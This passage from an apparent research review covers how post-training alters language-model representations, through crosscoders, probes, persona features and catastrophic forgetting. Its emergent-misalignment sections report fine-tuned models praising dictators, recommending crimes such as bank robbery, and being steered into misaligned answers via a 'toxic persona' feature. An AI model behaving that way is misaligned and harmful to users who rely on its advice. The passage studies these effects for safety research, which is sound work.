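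Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder without the length penalty, keeping only the strongest features in each batch. Most of its chat-only features passed the test, and many were easy to interpret. Some responded to requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, or questions about the model's feelings. Post-training therefore seems to produce some representations that the base model lacks. But they caution that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts.

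About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues tested how much these tokens matter by feeding the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model's upper layers, replacing only those at the template tokens with the chat model's own. This brought the hybrid's next-token probabilities about as close to the chat model's as did adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features at every position. Much of the model's assistant behaviour seems to depend on these few tokens, which ordinary web text doesn't contain. New representations at these tokens need not displace those the model uses for the user's words.

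The crosscoder's dictionary captures only part of the difference between the models. Adding all of the chat model's features to the base activations removed 78 per cent of the KL divergence from the chat model near the start of a response, but only 59 per cent over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference as the features did.

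### Information that does not reach the answer

If post-training mainly changes the readout, a model might represent something correctly while its answers get worse. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this by asking six base models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and their post-trained versions whether German texts had been written by a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, and each set mixed human texts with AI counterparts.

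Laubrock compared the probabilities the model gave to the answers "AI" and "human" for each text. Take one AI text and one human text at random, and let A be the chance that the model leans more towards "AI" for the AI text. The sensitivity is then

d′ = √2 × z(A)

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing gives A = 0.5 and d′ = 0. If A is 0.76, d′ is 1, and if A is 0.24, d′ is −1. A general bias towards answering "human" doesn't affect d′, because it shifts every text equally. A negative value means that the model tends to find human texts more AI-like than AI texts.

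| Texts | Probes, median d′ | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.42 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 | −0.41 |

Probes could identify the AI texts from every model's activations, but the models' own answers were often near or below chance. The information the probes used was shallow, since classifiers using only word frequencies did at least as well. In most conditions the models gave the same one-word answer to nearly every text, so d′ describes how they ranked the texts rather than how often they were right.

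Post-training reduced d′ by 0.34 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. The average fall was similar (0.29) when Laubrock used three different wordings of the prompt. But d′ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations, so the average is not a reliable guide to how post-training affects a particular model.

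The developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus, an open Swiss model, also published checkpoints from each stage of post-training. SFT accounted for almost all of the change on the textbook summaries. In OLMo 2, d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT and then stayed about the same through DPO and reinforcement learning. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt helped many models, but the post-trained version still did worse than its base model in all five pairs that Laubrock compared. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this set were less formal than the students' own. This may be one reason for the poor answers, and it may reflect an outdated stereotype from text about earlier AI systems.

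Post-training also changed how much the models adjusted their judgements when told what share of the texts were by AI. Laubrock gave the share as 20 per cent in one prompt and 80 per cent in another. An ideal judge would shift the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two prompts. The base models shifted by 0.06 to 0.51 times that amount, and five of the six post-trained models by 1.3 to 3.9 times. Part of the increase arises because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general.

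### A case where post-training repaired the answers

Laubrock also asked the models whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". With 748 pairs of true and false statements, the highest measurable d′ is 4.54:

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
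| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Four base models answered poorly even though a probe could correctly classify every statement as true or false from their activations. Post-training largely or completely corrected their answers. The Gemma results are less certain because those base models rarely gave either of the two expected answers. Post-training changed the answers much less for plain statements about varied facts. The base models' answers to these were already nearly as good as the probes', so a better readout could not improve them much.

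The geometry changed even though the probe scores were perfect. Laubrock trained another probe on plain statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") and applied it to the negated ones from the same model. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus it scored −1.28 and −1.43, apparently because it detected whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". After SFT it scored 0.69 and 3.05, so training had changed how the direction for truth in plain statements related to the representations of negated ones in both models.

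A probe for negated statements would not have revealed this, since in OLMo 2 such a probe transferred between the base and final models without loss in the upper layers. The truth direction can therefore transfer, as Du and colleagues found, even if post-training changes other parts of the activations considerably. Their prompts also contained four worked examples, which may have made the base and post-trained models treat the task more alike than Laubrock's prompts did.

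### Where in the network and the prompt the change occurs

For authorship, a hybrid with post-trained upper layers did not behave like the post-trained model, so post-training changed more than the last steps before an answer. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 and the SFT version had −0.04. A hybrid of the first 8 base layers and the top 24 SFT layers scored 0.59, while a hybrid of the first 8 SFT layers and the top 24 base layers scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the whole decline.

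Both Apertus hybrids fall outside their parents' range, so some of the effect comes from joining mismatched layers. When Laubrock tested hybrids on plain facts, they hardly left their parents' range. But the models judged those facts well, and a small disturbance is more likely to change how a model ranks texts when the model is close to guessing. The results still show that the difference depends partly on weights in early layers.

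Patching then showed which token positions accounted for the difference. At layer 16 of 32, swapping the two models' activations at the text tokens had almost no effect, but swapping them at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the difference between the models. In Apertus, inserting the base model's activations at these later positions raised the SFT model from −0.04 to 0.41. These results are consistent with the stitching experiments, because the early layers process the question as well as the text. They also resemble Minder and colleagues' finding about template tokens, which come between the user's text and the answer in a chat.

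Probes trained on one model's activations for the chat messages also worked on the other model's, losing at most 0.16 in d′. The newspaper and textbook probes lost little too, but this is weaker evidence because most of them were already at the maximum score. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, probes for authorship lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. Even probes trained afresh on the post-trained model did worse there in four of the six families on at least one set of texts, so post-training had evidently removed or obscured some information at that position.

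Several results contradict the idea that post-training leaves the text representation alone:

- In Apertus, exchanging the activations for the text transferred 22 to 64 per cent of the authorship difference in some of the lower layers. In OLMo 2, it transferred none at any layer.
- In OLMo 2, putting the SFT model's activations for a negated statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82 per cent of the repair. The base model's upper layers could read the new representation correctly.
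- The same exchange produced up to 45 per cent of the repair in Gemma 3 12B, 23 per cent in Apertus and 19 per cent in Gemma 3 4B.
- The arrangement of the text representations, measured with the CKA score that Park used, stayed very similar in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus (0.97 to 0.999). In the Gemma 3 models, the median across layers was only 0.80 to 0.83.

The OLMo 2 result for negation is the most important exception. It persisted when Laubrock put the statement before the question, so that the question could not affect how the model processed the statement. SFT must therefore have changed how OLMo 2 represents negation in general, as well as how it answers this question. The CKA scores are weaker evidence, because the measure is biased upwards with 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions.

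### Changing the readout with 2,000 labels

The direction of these changes may depend on whether the training data contain the task. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text was by a person or an AI. To test the explanation directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from the original SFT data, with about 2,000 added judgements of German news articles. The runs differed only in the added material. In one condition the labels followed a stereotype, marking more formal texts as AI regardless of who wrote them. The table gives the d′ of the answers:

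| Test texts | No added judgements | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Unrelated judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels made the models' answers much better on news and textbook texts, but worse than guessing on chat messages. The representations of the texts barely changed. Probes at the text positions transferred almost perfectly between the base and fine-tuned models. But at the answer position, probes for the newspaper segments lost about 2 in d′ in the models trained on correct labels.

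The model seems to have failed on chat messages because fine-tuning connected its answer to a signal for AI-written news that the base model already represented, and that signal was misleading on chat messages. Laubrock trained a probe on the original base model's activations to detect AI-written news, then applied it to the chat messages, where it tended to pick out the human ones. The probe's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for those trained on random labels. A classifier that counted words in the same news articles matched the correct-label models' answers less well, with a correlation of 0.32.

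This is good evidence that a little training can change a readout while leaving the text representation largely intact. It doesn't explain the decline after ordinary post-training, because training on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce it. The official SFT updated every weight on about 940,000 conversations, while Laubrock trained only low-rank adapters, so the study may underestimate how much full post-training changes representations.

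### How far the readout explanation goes

In an earlier study by Prakash and colleagues, cited by Laubrock, fine-tuning enhanced a mechanism the model already had for keeping track of objects. Minder and colleagues list several more studies that reached similar conclusions, but note that conclusive evidence is still lacking. Many of those studies examined only one mechanism or used very small models.

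Different post-training methods may have different effects. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* reports that reinforcement learning made signals inside models stronger and more varied, while changes from DPO were weaker or inconsistent. Stronger signals could come from the same features, so this result fits either explanation.

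The distinction between representation and readout also depends on the token position. The activations at a question or answer cue are representations too, and post-training often changes them substantially. The change Laubrock describes as a different readout of the text is therefore also a change in how the model represents the task. The evidence that representations persist is strongest for the text a model is given to read, though negation in OLMo 2 is a clear exception. Tülu's effective rank also shifts on web text, which suggests that the changes aren't limited to chat-template tokens.

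The readout explanation still accounts for most of these results better than wholesale rewriting does. Base activations nearly always work in post-trained models, the truth direction transfers, and most apparently new features were already in the base model. The readout explanation also fits a study by Lee and colleagues, cited by Du and colleagues, of a model trained with DPO to avoid toxic language. The vectors that promoted toxic text were still in the model, but it had learned many small adjustments that bypassed them.

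## How narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject sometimes changes a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The leading explanation is that fine-tuning reuses a representation the model already had. If this is correct, a model's behaviour can change widely while its pretrained representations stay largely in place.

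### From insecure code to bad answers on everything

The training data were 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found 20 per cent of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

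Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on nearly identical flawed code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Learning to write flawed code therefore can't explain the effect. The two datasets differ mainly in what they imply about the person writing the code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect advice in eight other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it can carry little information about a malicious character. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training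 draws on a representation already present in the model.

### How one shift could affect every subject

Their explanation has three steps:

1. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of speaker, whose traits tend to go together. A model predicts this text better if its activations track the kind of speaker, so it forms directions for personas, including malicious ones.
2. Fine-tuning data full of bad answers become more probable when the activations move along one of these directions. The move lowers the loss, so training reinforces it.
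3. Later layers use the same direction whatever the subject. The shift therefore changes answers about medicine and politics as well as code.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the security-course version might do less harm. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the odds are 999 to 1 that the assistant is a careful speaker rather than a malicious one. A careful speaker writes insecure code for 5 per cent of ordinary requests, and a malicious one for 80 per cent. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of a malicious speaker by 16, so after three examples the probability that the speaker is malicious is about 80 per cent. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, both speakers would supply it, so the odds don't change. Gradient descent would favour the same persona for the same reason, although it doesn't carry out this calculation.

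Nadaf calls this the inference account and contrasts it with an accumulation account, in which training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour too. The accumulation account doesn't require any link between insecure code and bad medical advice to exist before training.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for such a link by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations for pretraining text. They ran 44 questions through the model before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature by adding its direction to the activations while the model wrote.

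The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

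In mixtures of good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature rose when only 5 per cent were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on secure code for 35 updates, with four examples in each, reduced misalignment from the insecure-code dataset to 0.1 per cent. The same number of updates on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent but did not fully undo the narrow training, since that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Such quick recovery would be surprising if the original fine-tuning had destroyed the representations behind good behaviour.

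The dictionary came from pretraining text, so it could miss features that fine-tuning created. The results therefore show that existing features became stronger, but not that these features account for the whole change.

### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Nadaf identified a persona representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open assistant with 14 billion weights, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote a response under a neutral instruction, then processed that response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The response tokens were identical, so any difference in their activations came from the description of the speaker.

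The four strongest directions of difference formed a subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space. Nadaf repeated the procedure for four subjects, including code and sport. The resulting subspaces overlapped by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. About 82 per cent of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona subspace from the activations at three layers. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, each activation vector h becomes

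h − QQᵀh

Nadaf lifted the constraint before testing the model. Other runs removed the subspace at a different point or added its leading direction to the original model:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary fine-tuning; 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from activations after fine-tuning | 17.7% | 27.9% without removal; 28.2% with a random subspace removed |
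| Add its leading direction to the original model | up to 45.4% | 0.0% with a random direction |
| Remove it from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% with no filter |
| Keep only the part of the gradient along the subspace | 11.5% | 26.7% with no filter |

The first and third results are strong evidence that a representation present before fine-tuning can produce the broad change. Misalignment rose steadily as Nadaf added more of the direction, and 98 per cent of the answers were still coherent at the highest rate. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the fine-tuned model may also produce misaligned answers in other ways.

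It is less clear what the successful removal took away, because the model also stopped giving risky financial advice, which it had learned to do about 90 per cent of the time under ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the subspace may have prevented the model from representing a bad adviser, or perhaps any character at all. The random subspace is also a weak control because, despite having the same number of dimensions, it carries much less of the model's activity.

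The representation's origin is also uncertain. Nadaf extracted it from an instruction-tuned model, so pretraining may have formed it or alignment training may have sharpened it. The security-course result also did not hold in this model. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. This is a problem for the inference account, which relies on the educational version causing less misalignment.

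### Why gradient directions are a poor guide to reach

The fourth row of the table looks puzzling because the persona subspace mattered a lot in the activations but hardly at all in the gradient. For that test, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write each layer's results back into the activation vector, and prevented the updates from writing along that subspace. The model learned the financial task about as well as it did without this restriction.

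For example, suppose the frozen weights of a later layer turn each unit of activation along some direction a into five units along a persona direction p. The filter blocks every update that writes along p, but training can still add 0.2 units along a, which the frozen weights turn into 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit along p. Removing p from the activations blocks this route too, because it deletes the component along p whatever its source. Nadaf did not trace the actual route but concludes that the weights write the disposition "obliquely".

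The directions in which a gradient changes the weights therefore don't determine which representations will change. The single-layer rule still holds for each matrix, but a persona shift can arise from how a changed layer's output affects unchanged layers. To show that narrow data cannot affect a representation, one would have to trace an update's effects through the whole network.

The first step of training is not much more informative. For each dataset, Nadaf compared this step with the gradient that would most increase the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones:

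| Direction in weight space | Cosine with the misalignment gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.019 |
| First step on educational insecure code | 0.018 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.024 |
| First step on insecure code with responses mismatched to prompts | 0.032 |
| Complete updates of three misaligned models | 0.003 to 0.004 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Someone who used these cosines to predict which data would misalign the model would have picked harmless chat over insecure code. The insecure version of the code scored higher than the other version in 69 per cent of the groups of test prompts, which favours the inference account, but the difference is small. The complete updates, which did misalign their models, had lower cosines than any of the first steps.

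### Text about villains

If fine-tuning only has to reactivate a persona from pretraining, fine-tuning on web pages about villains might be enough. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They first used sparse autoencoders to find features that harmful fine-tuning strengthened in four open models. One feature of Google's Gemma 3 27B responded to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. Steering the model with this feature made up to 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. In the three smaller models, steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

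Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the harmful features. The documents came from the collection used for Olmo 3, because the developers of the four models don't publish their pretraining data. High-ranking documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and political blog posts. The sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone across many subjects. These results suggest what kind of text might have formed the features, but confirming this would require pretraining models with and without such documents.

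For the fine-tuning test, the team paired 1,000 highly ranked documents with suitable user prompts and lightly cleaned up the text. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as a starting point for a new question and answer. The results for Gemma 3 27B at the same learning rate were:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 4.58% | 32.08% |
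| Synthetic questions and answers based on the documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Harmful medical advice written by a model | 35.00% | 5.42% |

The human-written text didn't reliably produce emergent misalignment in any of the three models tested. Low learning rates had little effect, and higher ones mostly made the models incoherent. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

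The content still matters, because training on synthetic pairs based on random documents made only 3.96 per cent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned. But the form of the answers or the phrasing of model-written text must matter too, and the experiment doesn't separate them. When Vetter and colleagues trained on the raw documents, the targeted feature grew stronger in 21 of 23 cases, so a stronger feature doesn't guarantee misaligned behaviour.

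One interpretation they offer is that effective fine-tuning binds an existing persona to the assistant role. A story about a villain teaches the model to continue stories about villains, whereas a harmful answer to a user's question teaches it that the assistant itself behaves this way. Under this interpretation, the three-step explanation would also require the training examples to make the persona useful for predicting what the assistant writes.

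### Traces on unrelated text

If narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in every context, the shift should be detectable on text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 web texts through models before and after narrow fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions.

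The average differences were easy to interpret. The team inserted them into a prompt designed to turn an activation vector into words. For a model that had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences, the most probable words included "cat" and "kitty". For a model trained on false claims about baking, they included "Culinary". Adding the differences to the activations also made the models produce text resembling their fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

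A GPT-5 agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 models, after at most five exchanges with each. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 per cent, even with up to 50 exchanges.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on web text improved in two of them. Mixing web text into the training data reduced the traces, and with equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models also learned the intended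 false claims less well from the mixed data, especially a small Llama model.

Broad chat training left few traces or none. A constant shift may therefore come largely from narrow datasets, since training on a varied mixture is less likely to make a model represent any one subject or speaker in every context. Experiments on emergent misalignment probably overstate how far ordinary post-training moves a persona direction.

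Crosscoders, the shared feature dictionaries for two models, often miss these small shifts because features common to both models account for most of the activations they have to reconstruct. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), the training objective includes an extra loss

‖Δ − (W_fine-tuned − W_original) z‖²

Here Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, each W holds one model's feature directions, and z gives the strengths of features reserved for differences. Shared features cannot help reduce this loss. The method found features that influenced the fine-tuned behaviour in all ten models tested, while the best other crosscoder found them in six. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical models, the method found no such features.

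Steering the original model with the main feature from models trained on harmful advice made it misaligned too. Kassem and colleagues take this to mean that the original model had a latent capability for such behaviour. But steering with another feature made an original model endorse a false claim about oven temperatures that it had previously rejected, so steering can evidently introduce a particular error as well as bring out an existing disposition. The steering results show that the original model's later layers respond to the direction. Directions found before fine-tuning, like Nadaf's, are stronger evidence for a pre-existing persona.

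### A shift or a collapse

The persona explanation assumes that fine-tuning moves the assistant towards a darker character and leaves its repertoire of characters intact. Costa and Vicente argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (May 2026) that the repertoire itself deteriorates. They had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models answer 30 moral questions as 100 different personas, ten times each, and compared each original model with versions fine-tuned on insecure and on secure code.

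Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 per cent of its answers before this training, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. The same persona also answered the same question less consistently. The study's measure of repeatability fell by 75 per cent on average after training on insecure code, although training on secure code also reduced it by 60 per cent. The models showed no statistically detectable loss on a broad test of knowledge, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

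A simple change of character doesn't explain all the answers either. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic personas, but the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when they played no role. The differences between the personas' average answers grew by 70 per cent, whereas a complete collapse would have shrunk them, so "coarsening" might be a better description.

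Costa and Vicente also examined the geometry of the personas in Qwen3-235B, using the participation ratio of the variances λᵢ along the principal directions:

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Like effective rank, the participation ratio measures how many directions the points effectively vary along. If four personas lie at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), the variances along the two axes are 4 and 1, so the ratio is (4 + 1)²/(4² + 1²) = 25/17, or about 1.47. If fine-tuning adds (0, 5) to every point, all the personas move but the ratio stays the same. If it shrinks the second coordinate to a fifth of its size, the ratio falls to about 1.02, because the personas now differ much less along that direction.

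In the last layer, the ratio fell by 10.5 per cent after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two versions differed by only half a percentage point. The effect is therefore concentrated near the output, and most of the network shows little sign of collapse. The evidence comes from only one training run per dataset, and both runs badly damaged the model's open-ended answers, whose average coherence fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 45.6 after secure code and 51.2 after insecure code.

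A rigid shift cannot lower the participation ratio in the layer where it occurs, but it might lower it in later layers, which are nonlinear and could squeeze the shifted points together. Costa and Vicente accept that a shift and a collapse may happen at once. They propose repeating the harmful fine-tuning with an added objective that keeps the persona answers close to the original model's. If the assistant still became misaligned while its other personas kept their nuance and consistency on new questions, that would show that a shift can happen without a collapse.

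The quick recovery that Wang and colleagues observed suggests another test, in which researchers would fine-tune a misaligned model on about a hundred examples of secure code and then repeat the persona questionnaire. If the varied answers returned along with the good behaviour, the personas had probably survived. If only the good behaviour returned and the personas remained crude and inconsistent, the harmful training had damaged the personas themselves as well as the choice between them.

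## When post-training damages or overwrites pretrained representations

Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning new ones, is the main reason to doubt that post-training leaves a base model's representations in place. If harmful fine-tuning does damage a model's personas, that is an example of such forgetting. Forgetting can be severe even when the fine-tuning material is harmless. When Fang and colleagues trained a model on common sense using an ordinary low-rank method, it lost most of its accuracy in maths.

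### Forgetting as interference

Forgetting happens when two tasks depend on the same weights and only one of them supplies a gradient. For example, a model with two weights, w = (1, 1), and output w · x has learned in pretraining to output 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then fine-tuned to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The gradient changes only the first weight, because the second number of the input is zero, and training ends at w = (3, 1). The model now gives the correct output for (1, 0), but its output for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

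The weights (3, −1) would have given both right answers, so the model could have fit both tasks. Gradient descent didn't find them because nothing in the new data penalized errors on the old task. If the developer mixes the old example into the fine-tuning data, which is called replay, training reaches (3, −1).

Tasks in a language model overlap only partially, so forgetting is usually partial too. Having too few weights might also contribute, since a model that fits one body of text very closely may have to fit it less closely to learn another. But Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point out that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting in a model of the same size, so having too few weights can't be the whole explanation.

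### Lost information and unused information

A lower benchmark score can mean either that training erased some information or that the model still has it but no longer uses it. The difference matters for safety because a developer trying to remove hazardous knowledge needs it erased. It also matters when training accidentally lowers performance on a useful skill, since the developer would much prefer that the model still had the skill.

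Probing is one way to tell them apart, since a probe can find information even when the model answers incorrectly, as Laubrock's did. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may have moved to another token position or changed into a form that a linear classifier can't detect. A probe trained on many examples can also learn the task itself, so researchers need a control, such as the same probe on an untrained network.

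Brief retraining tests more directly whether the weights still hold the facts. Suppose a base model answers 80 of 100 unrelated factual questions correctly and its fine-tuned version answers 30. Researchers retrain the fine-tuned version on 50 of the questions and test it on the other 50. If its accuracy on the other 50 returns to nearly 80 per cent, the weights must still have held those facts, because the retraining never supplied them. If accuracy stays low, the facts are probably gone, although a different kind of retraining might still recover them. Fast relearning of the 50 questions used in retraining is weaker evidence, since a capable model can also learn 50 new facts quickly.

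### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

More pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, even when it improves the base model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found this effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and called it catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in its pretraining on Anthropic-HH, the collection of conversations that Li and colleagues also used. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3 per cent worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 per cent worse on ARC, a set of science questions. The 3-trillion-token version performed roughly as well as a model with half the pretraining.

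The decline began in the small model at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per weight. It did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, which the team tested up to 3 trillion tokens, or only about 430 per weight. This difference is to be expected if the ratio of tokens to weights matters. Olmo 3 7B was trained on roughly 850 tokens per weight. The experiments therefore leave open whether larger models, as developers currently train them, have this problem.

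To study the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then either added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models, and measured perplexity on web text (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). The same amount of noise, or fine-tuning at the same learning rate, raised perplexity more in models with more pretraining. As pretraining went on, the perplexity of the altered models first fell because the base model was improving, then rose because the damage was growing faster than the base model improved. Even with the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task, web-text perplexity eventually rose with more pretraining for models fine-tuned on maths, code and two of the classification tasks.

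Their theory uses a network of two matrices that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning the nth feature, of strength σₙ, lowers the pretraining loss by σₙ². But it also gives random noise one more thing to disturb. With d inputs and noise of size γ, the loss of the noisy network changes by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, then 2dγ² is 0.5. The bound for a feature of strength 1 is −0.5, so that feature could still lower the loss. A feature of strength 0.2 adds at least 0.06 to the loss, so a network that will later have this noise added would do better without it. In this theory, the weak features that pretraining adds last cause the harm. These results are for random noise, but the team proves a similar result for fine-tuning in the same simple network.

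Rofin and colleagues propose instead that the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining makes models fragile. They estimated a model's sharpness by adding a little noise to its weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. In two open models, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, the learning rate stays constant for most of pretraining and then drops. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply during the drop. In SmolLM3, forgetting and the change in representations after fine-tuning both rose suddenly at the same point.

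This suggests that token counts matter less than they seemed to, though they may still matter. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of their small models and still found that longer training increased the damage. Longer runs on that schedule also include more updates at low rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

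### Many small steps or a few large ones

The learning rate in fine-tuning has a clearer effect. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with a billion weights each at several learning rates, and compared them at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. The models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Their representations had also turned further from the base model's, measured by the average angle between the main directions of the two sets of activations.

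The reason seems to be that a longer step lowers the loss less per unit of length but rotates the representations just as much. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by 1 degree, while a step four times as long lowers the loss by 0.25 and rotates them by 4 degrees. To lower the loss by 1, the model needs ten small steps or four large ones. If the rotations are all in the same direction, the small steps rotate the representations by 10 degrees in total and the large ones by 16.

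Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task. However, they compared models by training loss and didn't report how well each handled new conversations, so developers can't use the study to estimate how much a lower rate would reduce performance.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

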